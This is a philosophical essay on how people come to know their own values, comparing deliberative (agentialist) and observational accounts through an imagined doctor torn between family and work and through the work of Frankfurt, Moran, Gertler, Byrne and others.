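# Knowing What You Value: Deliberation and Self-Observation

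## What it means to know what you value

Self-knowledge, as philosophers use the term, is a person's knowledge of their own mind, including what they believe, want, feel, intend and care about. Some of it takes no effort. A man who believes he is wearing socks does not have to investigate whether he believes it. Knowing one's own values takes more work, and people often get them wrong. Cassam, in *Knowing Yourself*, groups this knowledge with knowledge of one's character, emotions and abilities as "substantial" self-knowledge, and complains that philosophers have mostly preferred to study the easy kind. Yet people also speak about their own values with an authority they lack about anyone else's. When a woman says she cares about honesty, her friends do not normally ask for evidence. Philosophers disagree about how people can have this authority and still be wrong so often. Some hold that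 people know their values by making up their minds what to care about, so that a sincere statement of values expresses a commitment. Others hold that people discover their values by interpreting evidence about themselves.

It can be hard to know what you value. Ana, an imaginary hospital doctor, sincerely says that her family matters more to her than her work, yet she keeps volunteering for extra shifts. When she asks herself what she values, she can't learn much from the shifts alone. She may want the money for her children, feel guilty about leaving colleagues short-handed, or find home harder than the ward. Or she may care about medicine more than she has admitted.

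A person who wants to know what she values may want to find out what she already cares about, which is a fact about her that she hopes to get right. Or she may want to decide what to care about from now on. Similarly, someone who says "I don't know what matters most to me" may have a priority she can't identify, or she may not have formed one yet.

In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, given as lectures at Stanford in 2004, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005) draws a related distinction between the factual question of what a person does care about and the normative question of what the person should care about. He argues that the factual question has to come first. A thing is important, he reasons, only if it makes a difference that is itself important, so nobody can identify what is important without already having some way to tell which differences count. Frankfurt thinks this regress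 stops only at what the person in fact cares about. Someone who set aside every existing concern in order to choose neutrally would have no basis for choosing.

Frankfurt's opponents, whom he calls normative realists, believe that some things are worth caring about regardless of anyone's attitudes. If they are right, Ana can start by looking at the merits of family life and of medicine. But Frankfurt also observes that people reasonably take no interest in many things whose value they acknowledge, because those things do not fit into their lives. This holds on either view, so Ana can grant that devoted parents and devoted doctors both live well and still not have settled which life to put first.

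### Four accounts of valuing

What Ana has to find out, or settle, depends on what valuing is. On the simplest proposal, to value something is to believe that it is good. Michael Smith defended this view in the words "valuing is believing valuable", which Kubala (2017) quotes and disputes in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*. The view fits the way people defend their values, by pointing to what is good about the things they value. It also makes Ana's task easier, because she needs to know only what she believes about the worth of family and work, and she can usually discover that by thinking about family and work. The extra shifts would then show that she fails to act on her values, but would not cast doubt on what those values are.

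In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, David Lewis (1999) proposed that something is a value exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. This definition becomes circular if valuing something is then explained as believing it valuable. Lewis therefore needed an attitude he could describe without using the word "value", and he proposed that to value something is to desire to desire it.

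Suppose Ana wants to work on Saturday but wishes she had a much stronger desire to spend the day at home with her family. That wish is a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have. Because of it, Lewis could count her as valuing time with her family even though she wants the shift more. By the same test, a smoker who longs to be rid of the craving does not value cigarettes. To know that she values time with her family, Ana would have to know her second-order desires. Cassam applies this account to the British politician Tony Benn, who asked in an early diary whether he was a socialist. If Lewis is right, Benn needed to know whether he desired to desire such things as equality and social justice, which Cassam thinks is not easy to know. It may be hard for Ana too, because what feels like a wish to want more time at home may be a wish to stop feeling guilty.

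Frankfurt's central notion is caring. In *The importance of what we care about* (1982), he described a person who cares about something as invested in it, and so vulnerable to losses and open to benefits depending on how it fares. His later lectures explain how caring goes beyond wanting. Someone may idly want to flick away a crumb and be content to act on that desire, but not mind if the desire vanished. A person who cares about something wants to go on wanting it, feels that neglecting the desire is a lapse, and takes steps to revive it if it fades.

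For Frankfurt, love is a form of caring that needs no reasons and that nobody can start or stop at will. Parents ordinarily see their children as valuable because they love them, rather than loving them for some exceptional merit. If this is correct, Ana will learn little about her love for her family by assessing how good they are. She would have to know whether she benefits when they flourish and suffers when they are harmed, and whether she works to sustain her concern for them when long weeks at the hospital wear it down. Some of this depends on how she would respond in circumstances she has not yet faced, since people can be more vulnerable than they realise until they suffer a loss.

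Bennett Helm objects to Frankfurt's attempt to explain caring through the desires a person endorses. A reader of the news may wholeheartedly want to be moved by a desire to help the victims of a distant famine, and have no contrary desire, without really caring about them. The example also counts against Lewis, since this reader desires to desire to help them. In Helm's *Freedom of the Heart*, caring consists largely in a pattern of emotions focused on one object. To care about a goal is, among other things, to feel fear when something threatens it, hope when it comes within reach, anger at people who obstruct it and frustration at repeated failure. The person's desires must also fit these emotions. Frankfurt's lectures, by contrast, treat love as a matter of the will, with no particular feelings essential to it. Frankfurt would therefore have Ana ask which considerations she cannot help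 treating as reasons, while Helm would have her ask what her fears and hopes center on.

Samuel Scheffler's account joins several of these elements. In the opening essay of Scheffler's *Equality and Tradition* (2010), valuing something for its own sake is a compound of belief, emotion and reasons for action. Kubala sets out its four necessary conditions, which for Ana and her family would come to this:

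1. She believes that her family, or her life with them, is good or worthy.
2. She is susceptible to a range of emotions about them that vary with the situation, such as delight at a child's success or dismay at missing a birthday.
3. She is disposed to experience those emotions as appropriate. The dismay strikes her as merited, and does not embarrass her.
4. She is disposed to treat facts about them as reasons when she decides what to do. That her daughter has a concert on Thursday counts, for her, against working on Thursday.

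Ana would have to know all of this, and no single method seems suited to learning it. Thinking about her family may tell her what she believes about them, but she may learn whether dismay strikes her as merited only by feeling it. As for the fourth condition, she can give the concert weight and still decide that a short-staffed ward outweighs it, so volunteering for the Thursday shift does not show that she fails to value her family.

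It may show something about the comparison, though, since she says that family matters *more*. These accounts explain what it is to value a thing, and a person can satisfy any of them for both family and work. To rank the two, she also needs to know which concern gives way when they conflict, how often, and whether she is at peace with the result. Much of her uncertainty may be about this ranking rather than about whether she cares about her family at all.

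### Judging something valuable and valuing it

Valuing something can't be the same as judging it good if people can do one without the other. Helm describes a man much like Ana, in a story adapted from case studies of doctors and medical students. Martin is an executive who works long hours, takes pride in his career and finds it a chore to play with his two children when he gets home. His wife tells him how hurt the children are when he misses a play or a football match. He remembers how much his own father meant to him, and he comes to see that he and the children are missing something. But he sees this only "intellectually", as Helm puts it, and feels no great loss. He resolves to come to care about his family's interests, but Helm's point is that resolving to care is not yet caring. Martin will have to make himself do things that don't interest him, hoping that his feelings will change.

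Martin judges family life to be valuable but does not yet value it. A follower of Lewis could object that he does value it, since he wants to want it, and merely fails to live by his values. The two sides agree about Martin's state of mind and disagree about whether to call it valuing. His family would not feel valued, which is a good reason not to call it that. A gap between judging something valuable and valuing it is not always a fault. Kubala points out that people can in principle recognise the worth of any number of things, but have a limited capacity for emotional and practical involvement.

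Kubala also argues that, conversely, a person can value something without judging it valuable. In one example, Rafael thinks poorly of professional sport. He believes that society overpays athletes, that fans invent rivalries which sometimes turn violent, and that spectators waste their time. Then he lives in Munich during the 2008 European football championship. He starts watching matches in pubs, learns about the German players and talks football with his friends. When Germany loses the final to Spain, he is disappointed and feels no shame about it. Yet he still says that following football is not a worthy pursuit. He meets all of Scheffler's conditions for valuing it except the belief that it is valuable.

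One reply is that Rafael values the excitement of the tournament, not football, and judges that excitement to be good because it brings people together. Kubala suggests testing this by seeing whether he keeps watching once the tournament is over. Another reply is that Rafael has an unspoken belief that football is valuable after all. Kubala answers that the only grounds for attributing this belief to him are his new feelings and habits, so the belief adds nothing to the explanation. That answer is persuasive up to a point, but the argument depends on how much "judging good" involves. Zhang, in *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur*, accepts much of Kubala's account but keeps a judgment of goodness in it, by allowing that a person can judge a thing good without attributing any impersonal value to it. This dispute doesn't affect Martin's case, which is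 more relevant to Ana.

These accounts can be combined into a working definition: to value something is to care about it in a lasting way, which usually involves judging it good, being ready to act for it, and having feelings that depend on how it fares. The word "usually" allows for cases like Rafael's. A value judgment is the belief that something is good or worth caring about, and a person may hold it without valuing the thing. Ana's statement about her family could therefore be correct as a value judgment but mistaken about what she values. That is her situation if she resembles Martin, but probably not if she lies awake over the bedtimes she has missed.

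### Avowal, attribution and the two routes

Suppose Ana tells her partner, "You and the children matter more to me than my job." This may be an avowal, a statement of her attitude that is based on her reasons for holding it and commits her to it. If asked why, she would talk about her family: the children are small, they need her, and there is nobody she would rather be with. Her partner could fairly hold her to what she said the next time the hospital calls her in to work.

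Ana might tell a friend, "I think work matters to me more than anything. By noon on a day off I'm restless." This is an attribution, a statement based on evidence that she has the attitude, as a statement about another person would be. A colleague who had noticed the same restlessness could draw the same conclusion about her. Ana takes no stand on whether work deserves that place in her life, and she may make the remark with regret.

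Each kind of statement goes with a route to knowledge. Deliberative self-knowledge is knowledge of an attitude gained by making up one's mind about the matter it concerns. Someone choosing what to wear, for example, has no hidden intention to detect before the choice, and afterwards knows what they intend without having gathered evidence about themselves. Richard Moran built a theory of self-knowledge around this route. Philosophers who favour it often recommend the transparency method, which answers a question about one's own attitude, such as "Do I believe it?", by answering a question about the world, such as "Is it true?" Observational self-knowledge is knowledge of an attitude gained from evidence about oneself.

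If deliberation and self-observation lead to any facts, those facts are about the same attitude. Ana does not base her avowal on evidence, but evidence can still count against it. If she takes the next six Saturday shifts, her partner has reason to doubt what she said, and she cannot dismiss those shifts as irrelevant by saying she was expressing a commitment.

It is harder to say whether the deliberative route works for values than for choices about clothes. Martin has made up his mind but does not yet care. If Frankfurt is right that love is not a conclusion drawn from reasons, then Ana cannot reason her way into loving her family, and the reasons she offers her partner may strike her as reasons only because she already loves her family. But caring, as Frankfurt describes it, includes a commitment to keep a desire alive, and people do make commitments by deciding.

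First-person authority is the special standing that people's statements about their own minds have. It may be epistemic, because Ana is often better placed than others to know what she feels. It may be practical, because what she cares about is partly hers to decide, and saying that she cares about something can help make it true. Or it may be moral, because other people owe respect to her account of her own life. Ana can have one kind of authority without another. A partner who has watched her for ten years may predict her choices better than she does and still have no standing to decide what she will care about.

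Other people can observe Ana's conduct, but she also has evidence about herself from what Cassam calls internal promptings: passing thoughts, images, feelings and inner speech. Cassam uses "behaviourism" for the view that substantial self-knowledge rests on behavioural evidence, and rejects it as crude. Other people can see from the hospital's rota that Ana took the Saturday shift, but only if she tells them will they know that her spirits sank as she parked the car, or that she spent a quiet hour on the ward picturing her children's breakfast. Cassam holds that people come to know their values largely by inference from evidence of this sort, though they still have to interpret it. Ana's low spirits in the car park might come from missing her family or from having had five hours' sleep.

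## Knowing by making up your mind

Ana could think about her family and the ward and decide which should come first, instead of working out why her spirits sank in the car park. Agentialists believe that people ordinarily know their own attitudes in roughly this way. In their view, self-knowledge has a special standing because we are the agents of our attitudes and answerable for them. They argue mainly from beliefs and intentions, so we still need to ask how much of their view holds for values.

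Richard Moran made an influential case for agentialism in a 2001 book. In a short summary of it, *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (2004), Moran asks why there should be any difference between how a person knows her own mind and how she knows someone else's. He answers that she helps determine what she thinks and wants, and nobody else can do this for her.

### Finding out and deciding

Moran distinguishes theoretical questions about oneself from deliberative ones. A person answers a theoretical question, such as "What was I about to do?", by discovering a state of mind she already has. She answers a deliberative question, such as "What am I going to do now?", by making a decision or commitment.

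"I don't know what I want" can express either question, just as "I don't know what matters most to me" can. Moran takes his account of the deliberative case from the British philosopher Stuart Hampshire. Hampshire wrote that when someone who has been choosing finally knows what she wants, it is because she has formed a desire, not because she has managed to describe one she already had. Statements about feelings can be read in the same two ways. "I don't know how I feel about that" often means "I don't know what to feel about it". But a man who notices that he is self-conscious around a friend, and oddly jealous when she talks to other people, may ask "What is this that I feel?" because he wants the right name for a feeling he already has.

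For Moran, deliberation ends in the attitude itself, just as practical reasoning ends in an intention and not only in an opinion about what would be best. Passing judgment on an attitude is not enough, since a person can also pass judgment on what she wanted ten years ago or on what her neighbour wants. Martin, the executive in Helm's story who sees only "intellectually" that he is missing something with his children, has an opinion about what would be best, but by Moran's standard he has not finished deliberating. An agentialist can therefore accept that judging something valuable falls short of valuing it, but then has to explain what further thinking Martin could do.

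Moran also takes from Hampshire the idea that people author their beliefs. Many thoughts pass through a person's mind, but she believes only the few she endorses as true. On the drive to work, it may cross Ana's mind that her children would manage perfectly well without her. To learn whether she believes this, she has to consider whether it is true, rather than notice how often the thought comes back.

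### The gambler's resolution

Jean-Paul Sartre described a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop. When temptation returns, he looks to his resolution for protection and finds what seems to be only the memory of an idea. Moran uses the example to show that a resolution is both a commitment, which the gambler made and has to carry out, and a psychological fact about him. The fact has a certain strength, and anyone who knows his history can use it to predict what he will do. Sartre called these two aspects of a person "transcendence" and "facticity".

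Moran does not think the resolution becomes unreliable merely because the gambler looks at it as a fact. Other people's resolutions can look very solid, as in David Hume's example of a prisoner who would sooner work on the stone and iron of his cell than on the will of his gaoler. The gambler goes wrong because he wants to rely on his resolution as he might rely on a wall, without endorsing it. But the resolution can support a prediction only as long as he stands by it, and he stands by it because of his reasons for quitting. If he stops thinking about those reasons and instead looks for evidence that he will quit, he shows that he is still undecided, and the evidence gets worse.

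Making a resolution involves both committing yourself and facing your record, and people can use either to evade the other. A man who has often let his friends down may dismiss his record by announcing that he is a new person. Or he may avoid committing himself by telling them that whether he will do it again is an empirical question, and that they know the odds as well as he does. Ana would be doing the second if she told her partner that, judging by the rota, she would probably miss Thursday's concert. The forecast could well be accurate, and Moran agrees that people should be realistic about their own histories. But on his view she would be forecasting something that is hers to decide.

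### A person with perfect evidence

Moran argues that someone could have complete and certain knowledge of her own attitudes and still lack ordinary self-knowledge. She might infer her attitudes from her behaviour, dreams, passing thoughts and feelings, or read her own mind directly, as if by telepathy. Either way, she might be unable to speak for any of the attitudes she reported. For example, she could correctly report that she resents her brother, but her answer to whether he had done anything to deserve it would have no bearing on the resentment or on her report of it. Moran's own example is a patient in psychoanalysis.

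He concludes that first-person authority has two parts, access and endorsement. Access means that people can usually say what they think without consulting evidence. Endorsement means that a person who says she believes something also commits herself to its being true. Being more certain of what she believes would improve only her access. Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that we say "I hope you'll come", and not "I believe I hope you'll come." A guest who received the second invitation would not feel more welcome if the host explained that he was sure he hoped so. Ana's daughter would probably react the same way if she heard that her mother had excellent evidence of valuing her.

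Moran also argues that nobody could treat all of their own statements as mere evidence. A therapist may treat what a client says about his grandmother's death as a symptom, to be weighed with others. If the client took this attitude to everything he said, even his saying that he wasn't sure what he felt would be another symptom, and perhaps a misleading one. His words would also become worse evidence, because they were good evidence only when he meant them. He couldn't even work out a route across town and take the answer as what he now believed. People can therefore suspend their authority over one troubled attitude, but they couldn't go on reasoning if they suspended it over all of their attitudes.

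These arguments show that a person who had only evidence to go on about herself would lack something important. It is less obvious that she would lack knowledge, since we have assumed that all her reports are true and certain.

### Tossing the coin again

Moran's next example is a person who cannot decide whether to take a job. She tells herself that she will accept if a coin lands heads, then tosses it and gets heads. She wonders whether she should be bound by the result, and thinks of tossing again to make sure.

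Moran argues that the second toss is pointless. If she has committed herself to the first result, she has nothing to check. If she hasn't, something about the job is presumably bothering her, and she should think about that. She also has fresh evidence that she may not abide by a coin toss, which makes it harder to commit herself to the next one. The coin had only the authority she gave it, so tossing it again reopens the decision, though it may look like a cautious check on the result.

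People also toss coins to find out what they wanted all along. Moran allows for this, but he says that when the coin lands, the person vividly imagines having taken the job and finds that she doesn't like it. She is then attending to the job and her reasons for disliking it, not to the coin. This seems right about some cases but too simple for others. She may feel dismayed before she can think of any reason for it. She would then have to interpret her dismay, as Ana has to interpret her low spirits, and would be learning about herself partly from evidence.

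### Desires that answer to reasons

The argument so far depends on the idea that some attitudes respond to reasons. Moran calls these attitudes "judgment-sensitive", a phrase he takes from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. They normally change when the person's view of the reasons for them changes. Thirst doesn't work this way, but wanting to change jobs usually does. If a man learns that the new job involves heavier lifting and a more toxic workplace than his present one, he loses his justification for wanting it and normally stops wanting it. Few such desires begin in explicit deliberation, but what matters to Moran is that each could be the conclusion of some reasoning.

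There are two ways of being active towards a desire. A man who pinches himself is active, but the pain is still something that happens to him. Likewise, he could produce a desire in himself through training, drugs, the help of friends, or throwing himself into a situation that will force a response. Moran thinks he would still be passive towards that desire, even though he had produced it. Compare a traveller who concludes that he really wants to put off his trip to Isfahan until he can stay longer than a week. He doesn't then set about producing the desire, and he doesn't expect to be able to keep it if his reasons for it collapse. Moran compares the difference to that between simply moving one's arm and lifting a paralysed arm with the other hand.

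This contrast causes trouble when agentialists turn to values. Martin plans to play with his children in the hope that his feelings will change, which on Moran's account is working on himself from outside. Yet his plan seems sensible and responsible, and many people have come to care about a child or a profession by acting as if they already did. In *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, Moran (2004) accepts that people can, and sometimes must, take responsibility for their attitudes from outside. But he does not think that this kind of responsibility enables a person to speak for the attitude.

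Moran denies that people adopt their attitudes at will, though talk of making up one's mind can suggest that they do. He says that his emphasis on deliberation rules out this view, which philosophers call voluntarism. Someone deliberating about whether to believe a claim has to consider reasons that bear on whether it is true, and wanting to believe it is not such a reason. Similarly, Ana might feel less guilty if she put her family first. That would be a reason to be glad of having that priority, but it would not show that her family should come first.

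Jane Heal objected that factors beyond our control largely form our minds for us. Moran agrees. Most beliefs never pass through deliberation, he says, and his view requires only that people can sometimes reach a conclusion on the basis of reasons. He adds that even beliefs we can't help having may depend on our reasons. A man looking round his kitchen can't help believing that there are dishes on the counter, because he has no reason to doubt his eyes. If experimenters had told him that they were feeding him unreal images, he might well withhold the belief, though Moran concedes that the inclination to believe sometimes persists.

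### From reasons to knowledge

Even if Ana's reasons shape her attitudes, it doesn't follow that she can know those attitudes by thinking about her reasons. Moran makes the connection with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's work on intention. A man is pumping water from a cistern, and the pump handle clicks out a rhythm as he pumps. He knows that he is pumping water because that is what he decided to do, for reasons he could give. If he learns about the rhythm only by listening, he is not making it for any reason, and he is not making it intentionally.

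Moran generalises this to attitudes. If a person could learn of her own intention only by watching herself, that would suggest her reasons did not determine it. This is why he thinks it matters how people come to know their attitudes, not only whether they get them right.

It is still puzzling that Ana can learn a fact about herself by thinking about her family, and every use of the transparency method raises the same puzzle. Moran answers that a person who is entitled to assume that her reasoning determines her attitude may find out what the attitude is by doing the reasoning. He acknowledges that everything rests on this assumption. When a person's reasons do not in fact determine her attitude, she loses the authority that came with the assumption, and he describes the underlying capacity as "partial, fragile, and imperfect".

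### What Burge, Bilgrami and Boyle add

Tyler Burge derives the entitlement from our duties as thinkers, as Brie Gertler explains in the handbook chapter *Agency and self-knowledge*. Rational people ought to avoid inconsistent beliefs and to fit their beliefs to their evidence. They can do this only if they can know what they believe. So they must be entitled to rely on their judgments about their own attitudes, or the duty would make no sense. Burge explains why people have this entitlement, but he does not describe a particular method by which they exercise it.

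Burge also argues that observation could not supply the knowledge that critical reasoning requires. He imagines a juror who believes the defendant is guilty, recognises that the evidence is weak, and finds that the belief persists. The juror must then look for a way to get rid of it. Burge holds that in genuine critical reasoning, seeing that a belief is unjustified immediately counts against holding it, because the thinker reviews the belief from the same point of view from which she holds it.

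In *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment* (2010), Akeel Bilgrami draws a distinction that bears directly on values. A desire to smoke may be an urge, or it may be a commitment, the thought that one ought to smoke. We would doubt that a person had an urge if she never acted on it, even in suitable conditions, but she can have a commitment and often fail to live up to it, provided that she tries to do better. Bilgrami argues that nobody can try to live up to a commitment without knowing about it, so people must know what their commitments are. He extends the argument to urges that lead to action, claiming that other people can justifiably resent what someone does only if she knows the attitudes she is acting on.

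Bilgrami knows that self-deception looks like a counterexample. Suppose a woman thinks she believes her health is fine, but her friends can see that she is very anxious about it. She seems to be mistaken about what she believes. Bilgrami's view is that she does believe she is healthy, but also believes, without knowing it, that she is or may be ill. He could similarly say that Ana's extra shifts show only that she has a conflicting attitude she hasn't noticed, not that she lacks a commitment to putting her family first.

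This keeps what Ana says true, but if valuing her family also involves feelings and a readiness to act, she can know that she has the commitment and still not know most of what she wanted to find out. Gertler makes the related criticism that Bilgrami's argument applies most naturally to conscious attitudes that a person would readily endorse, and hardly anyone doubts that people know those.

Matthew Boyle's *Transparency and Reflection* (2024) tries to explain why it is reasonable to move from thinking about the world to knowing one's own mind. In his introduction to a symposium on the book, Boyle describes self-knowledge as putting into words an awareness that all rational beings already have. Suppose a woman thinks "I am going to go shopping". If she has decided to go, she will support this thought by saying what is good about going, and start planning how to get to the shops. If she is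 only predicting that she will go, she will support it with evidence, perhaps that her husband is going to make her. Boyle argues that when she has decided, her way of thinking about the trip already includes an implicit awareness of her intention, so she only has to reflect and make that awareness explicit to know that she intends to go.

Byrne (2025), in *Comment on Matt Boyle's Transparency and Reflection*, objects that the example does not establish this. The woman's belief that she will go shopping does play a special role in her thinking when it comes from a decision, but it could play that role without her being aware of the decision. Dorit Bar-On, a commentator in the symposium, raised a different objection. If the implicit awareness takes very little understanding, it hardly seems to be awareness of oneself, and if it takes a lot, creatures without that understanding could not have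 the beliefs and desires we normally credit them with. Boyle replied that a small child can talk about "this" cup, using the word only for a cup she can see, before she has any concept of seeing. The child is then sensitive to whether she sees the cup, but a critic can still ask, following Byrne, why that sensitivity should count as awareness of her own seeing.

The disagreement continues. *Understanding baseless self knowledge* accepts Boyle's general approach but questions one of its commitments. In *Replies to Moran, Gallois, and Bar-On and Johnson*, Byrne (2026) defends a rival theory of transparency against Moran and others.

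### Does agency explain the knowledge?

Gertler observes that when someone kicks a can, she affects the can, but when she sees it bounce down the road, the can affects her. Acting on something and knowing about it normally involve causation in opposite directions. So the fact that Ana has made up her mind may explain why she has an intention without explaining how she knows she has it.

Gertler (2018), in *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, acknowledges Moran and Burge's answer that agency gives people a right to make judgments about their own attitudes. On this reading, agentialism is the claim that self-knowledge in central cases rests on such a right, which does not reduce to evidence, reliability or anything else of that kind. Empiricists hold that self-knowledge needs only these ordinary kinds of support. Gertler defends empiricism by imagining Burge's juror split into two people.

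Both jurors believe that the defendant is guilty, then come to see that the evidence is weak. The deliberative juror immediately drops the belief. The detached juror keeps it, and eventually gets rid of it by repeatedly picturing the defendant asleep in bed at the time of the crime. Gertler compares them to a real marine corporal, Sebastian Gallegos, who lost an arm in Afghanistan. Before the injury, he could simply raise his arm to salute an officer. While learning to use a robotic replacement, he has to think about flexing a biceps he no longer has. He has the same reason to salute in both cases, but he could act on it directly only before the injury.

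In Gertler's terms, a person occupies the "agential position" on doing something, relative to certain reasons, if she can do it directly on the basis of those reasons. Only the deliberative juror occupies this position on giving up her belief. Gertler grants the agentialists that this difference is real and important, but it need not be a difference in how the jurors know their own minds. Suppose both jurors first learned of their beliefs by picturing the defendant, noticing that he seemed guilty in the picture, and inferring that they believed him guilty. They would have known their beliefs equally well, and on the same evidence. The jurors differ only later, when reasons lead the deliberative juror, but not the detached one, to give up the belief.

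Gertler suggests that the deliberative juror can infer from the weakness of the evidence that she has stopped believing in the defendant's guilt. This inference is reliable because her beliefs do follow her evidence. She may also have noticed that they tend to do so when she has little emotional stake in the matter. Either way, her agency explains why the method works, but reliability or evidence justifies her conclusion, as with any other knowledge.

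Gertler also describes a father, Roy, who is deciding whether to lend his daughter money to open a restaurant. He knows that most restaurants close within a year. But he loves her and wants her to succeed, so he plays up her cooking, plays down her inexperience in business, and concludes that the restaurant will probably do well. He can report this belief correctly just by going over what he takes to be the evidence, even though his hopes, not his reasons, produced the belief, which then shaped how he saw those reasons. Ana could be in the same position if her wish to be on the ward led her to give great weight to how badly it needed her. Her reasons would then lead her to report her attitude correctly, without any help from rational agency.

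### The agentialist reply and what it leaves open

*The same gambler* gives agentialists their best reply. Suppose that the deliberative juror sees that the evidence is weak, recalls that her beliefs generally follow the evidence, and infers that she has probably stopped believing in the defendant's guilt. Until she draws this inference, she is treating it as an open question whether her reasoning has settled her mind, so she hasn't yet made up her mind. The inference also ends in another judgment, which she has to accept as her own view without checking whether she has really accepted it. If every conclusion needed such a check, nobody could ever conclude anything. At some point people must stand by what they have concluded, and agentialists think that our right to do this underlies the rest of our self-knowledge. *More than Just a Passing Cognitive Show* (2022) likewise argues that, in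 the central cases, people must exercise rational agency to know their attitudes.

The reply works against an empiricist who demands evidence at every step, but Gertler does not have to demand it. An empiricist can say that people simply assume their attitudes follow their reasons, and that they gain knowledge this way because the method is reliable enough, whether or not they have checked. Moran sees no conflict between his view and theories on which knowledge is a matter of reliability. The remaining dispute is over whether agency adds a justification of its own or only makes the method reliable.

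Agentialists have proposed more than one source for that extra justification. Gomes (2026), in *Replies to Paul, Brennan, O'Brien*, argues that we have practical rather than theoretical grounds for accepting that we are the agents of our thinking. This may explain why it makes sense to live on that assumption, but it is harder to see how it could make the assumption more likely to be true. Another proposal is that agents have a special kind of knowledge of what they are doing, which does not consist in beliefs about it. Lam (2026), in *Dialectic Delicacies in Arguing for Agential Knowledge*, discusses the parallel case of knowing one's own actions and points out that people also have ordinary beliefs about their actions. Adding a second kind of knowledge does not explain how those beliefs are justified.

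Gertler claims only to have answered agentialism's main challenge to empiricism, not to have refuted agentialism, and on that point Gertler has the stronger case. Empiricists can account for the same knowledge without appealing to a special entitlement. But agentialists are right that a person who had only evidence about herself could not answer for her attitudes, and Ana's family may care more about whether she can answer for hers than about how accurately she describes herself.

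Values raise a further difficulty, because deliberation settles only some of what valuing involves. Suppose Ana thinks it over one Sunday and concludes that her family comes first. She knows what she has concluded, and if she has also decided to turn down next Saturday's shift, she knows she intends to. She doesn't yet know whether she will still be restless by noon on Saturday, or whether she will be glad to be at home. She also hasn't learned whether her family or her work mattered more to her over the past ten years.

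## Answering "What do I value?" by asking what is valuable

Ana used the transparency method when she reached her Sunday conclusion by thinking about her family and the ward, and hardly about herself. Moran bases the method on our agency, but other philosophers defend it as an ordinary way of getting knowledge. It works well for beliefs, less well for desires, and even less well for values.

### From beliefs to desires

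The British philosopher Gareth Evans described the method in 1982. He observed that if someone asks you "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?", you attend to the same facts as if they had asked "Will there be a third world war?" You think about armies and alliances, reach a view, and report it as your belief. So you answer "Do I believe P?" by answering "Is P true?"

The two questions can have different correct answers, since you may expect a war that never comes, but you consult the same reasons in answering them. Conlan, Merlo and Wright (2020), in *Eyes Directed Outward*, point out exceptions. Someone who has never thought about the matter, for example, can say straight away that she has no view. They also note that Evans never offered the method as a general account of self-knowledge. Ashwell (2012), in *Deep, dark…or transparent?*, adds that a person must rely on evidence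 she already has. If she reads today's news before answering, she may form a new belief, which won't show what she believed before.

Byrne, in *Knowing What I Want*, turns Evans's remark into a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p. This looks like terrible reasoning, since the fact that there is a coin in my pocket is no evidence that Pam, in the next office, believes there is. But anyone who applies the rule to herself already takes p to be true, so her conclusion about her own belief will be correct even if p is false. Byrne thinks this explains both why people are usually right about their own beliefs and why they can't use the same method on anyone else.

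Boyle calls the inference "mad" because facts about armies do not support a conclusion about what somebody believes. Edward Mark describes the resulting dilemma in *Looking Without to See Within*, on the Blog of the APA. If a person starts from the knowledge that she has accepted p, she already has the self-knowledge that the rule should give her. If she starts from p alone, her reasoning is mad. Byrne accepts that true beliefs do not always amount to knowledge, but holds that critics bear the burden of proof when a rule is this dependable.

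On this approach, a person answers "Do I want X?" by asking "Is X desirable?" Some philosophers have doubted that anyone could learn what they want by answering a question about the world. Byrne responds with the example of a diner whose companion suggests either an Indian restaurant across the street or a sushi bar across town. The diner compares the food, the décor and the journey, none of which is a fact about his desires. He concludes that the Indian restaurant is the better option and says, "I want to go to the Indian."

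This suggests the rule that if doing something is your best option, you should believe that you want to do it. Byrne rejects this rule for two reasons. The diner may also want sushi, even though it is his second choice. And if he dislikes both cuisines and his companion, the Indian restaurant may be his best option even though he doesn't want to go there. Byrne therefore replaces "best" with "desirable", meaning that the option has qualities that cause people to desire things, such as being pleasant or excellent. The revised rule is that if doing something is a desirable option, you should believe that you want to do it.

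### The cyclist on the sofa

This rule can still lead to mistakes. Byrne imagines lying miserably on a sofa on a sunny day. He knows that a bike ride by the river would be enjoyable and would cheer him up, but he doesn't want to go, and he doesn't especially want to stay on the sofa either. Byrne considers the rule reliable in practice because people usually want what they think is desirable, but it needs an exception.

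Under the exception, a person will not conclude that she wants to do the desirable thing if she believes that she intends to do something else, that she can't do both, and that the other thing is neither desirable nor better overall. If the cyclist really wanted to go out, nothing would be keeping him on the sofa. Byrne adds a rule for the opposite case: if doing something is undesirable, believe that you do not want to do it.

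Suppose Ana has agreed to work on Saturday and asks herself whether she wants to be at home. She thinks a day at home would be delightful. If the ward badly needs her, she can regard the shift as the better choice overall, so the exception does not apply and she concludes that she wants to be at home. But the exception does apply if the ward is fully staffed, the work will be dull, and she doesn't need the money. She then can't conclude that she wants to be at home merely because it would be delightful, since she would have to explain why she isn't staying there. This seems a sensible way to reason.

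Ashwell objects that the exception is too narrow, because a person can know that she doesn't want to exercise even when the sofa's comfort gives her a reason to stay on it. Ashwell also argues that people sometimes need to know their desires before they can know their intentions. Someone may think, "A run would be best, but I just don't want to, so I'm not going." If nothing else favors staying put, her lack of desire is her only reason for deciding to stay, so she can't learn of it from her intention. This objection is convincing when someone deliberately decides not to run, but it has less force against Byrne's cyclist, who might stay where he is without reasoning about it.

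Another worry is that "desirable" may just mean "desired", which would make the rule useless. Byrne replies that people rarely consult their desires when they assess an option. Someone deciding whether to join a discussion in the next room thinks about whether she'll say something clever or embarrass herself, not whether she wants to join. Conlan, Merlo and Wright make a better objection. Byrne admits that the relevant sense of "desirable" is easy to miss, but nobody finds it hard to understand "Do I want to?", so it would be odd if people answered that question by asking one they could so easily misunderstand.

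### Causes, grounds and reasons

Fernández (2007), in *Desire and Self-Knowledge*, proposed that we form beliefs about our desires based on our grounds for those desires. In a later book, *Transparent Minds*, he used "ground" to mean a normal cause of an attitude, whether or not that cause is a good reason for the attitude. On this view, a person finds out whether she wants something by looking for a state in herself that normally produces such a desire, without having to look for the desire directly.

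According to a review of *Transparent Minds*, Fernández recognises three kinds of grounds for desires. Ana may value a day at home for itself. She may want her partner to be less angry with her and believe that a day at home would help. Or she may have what Fernández calls an urge, in which being away from home feels unpleasant. Any of these could cause both her desire to be at home and her belief that she has that desire. Her belief would be justified because the normal causes of a desire tend to occur together with it.

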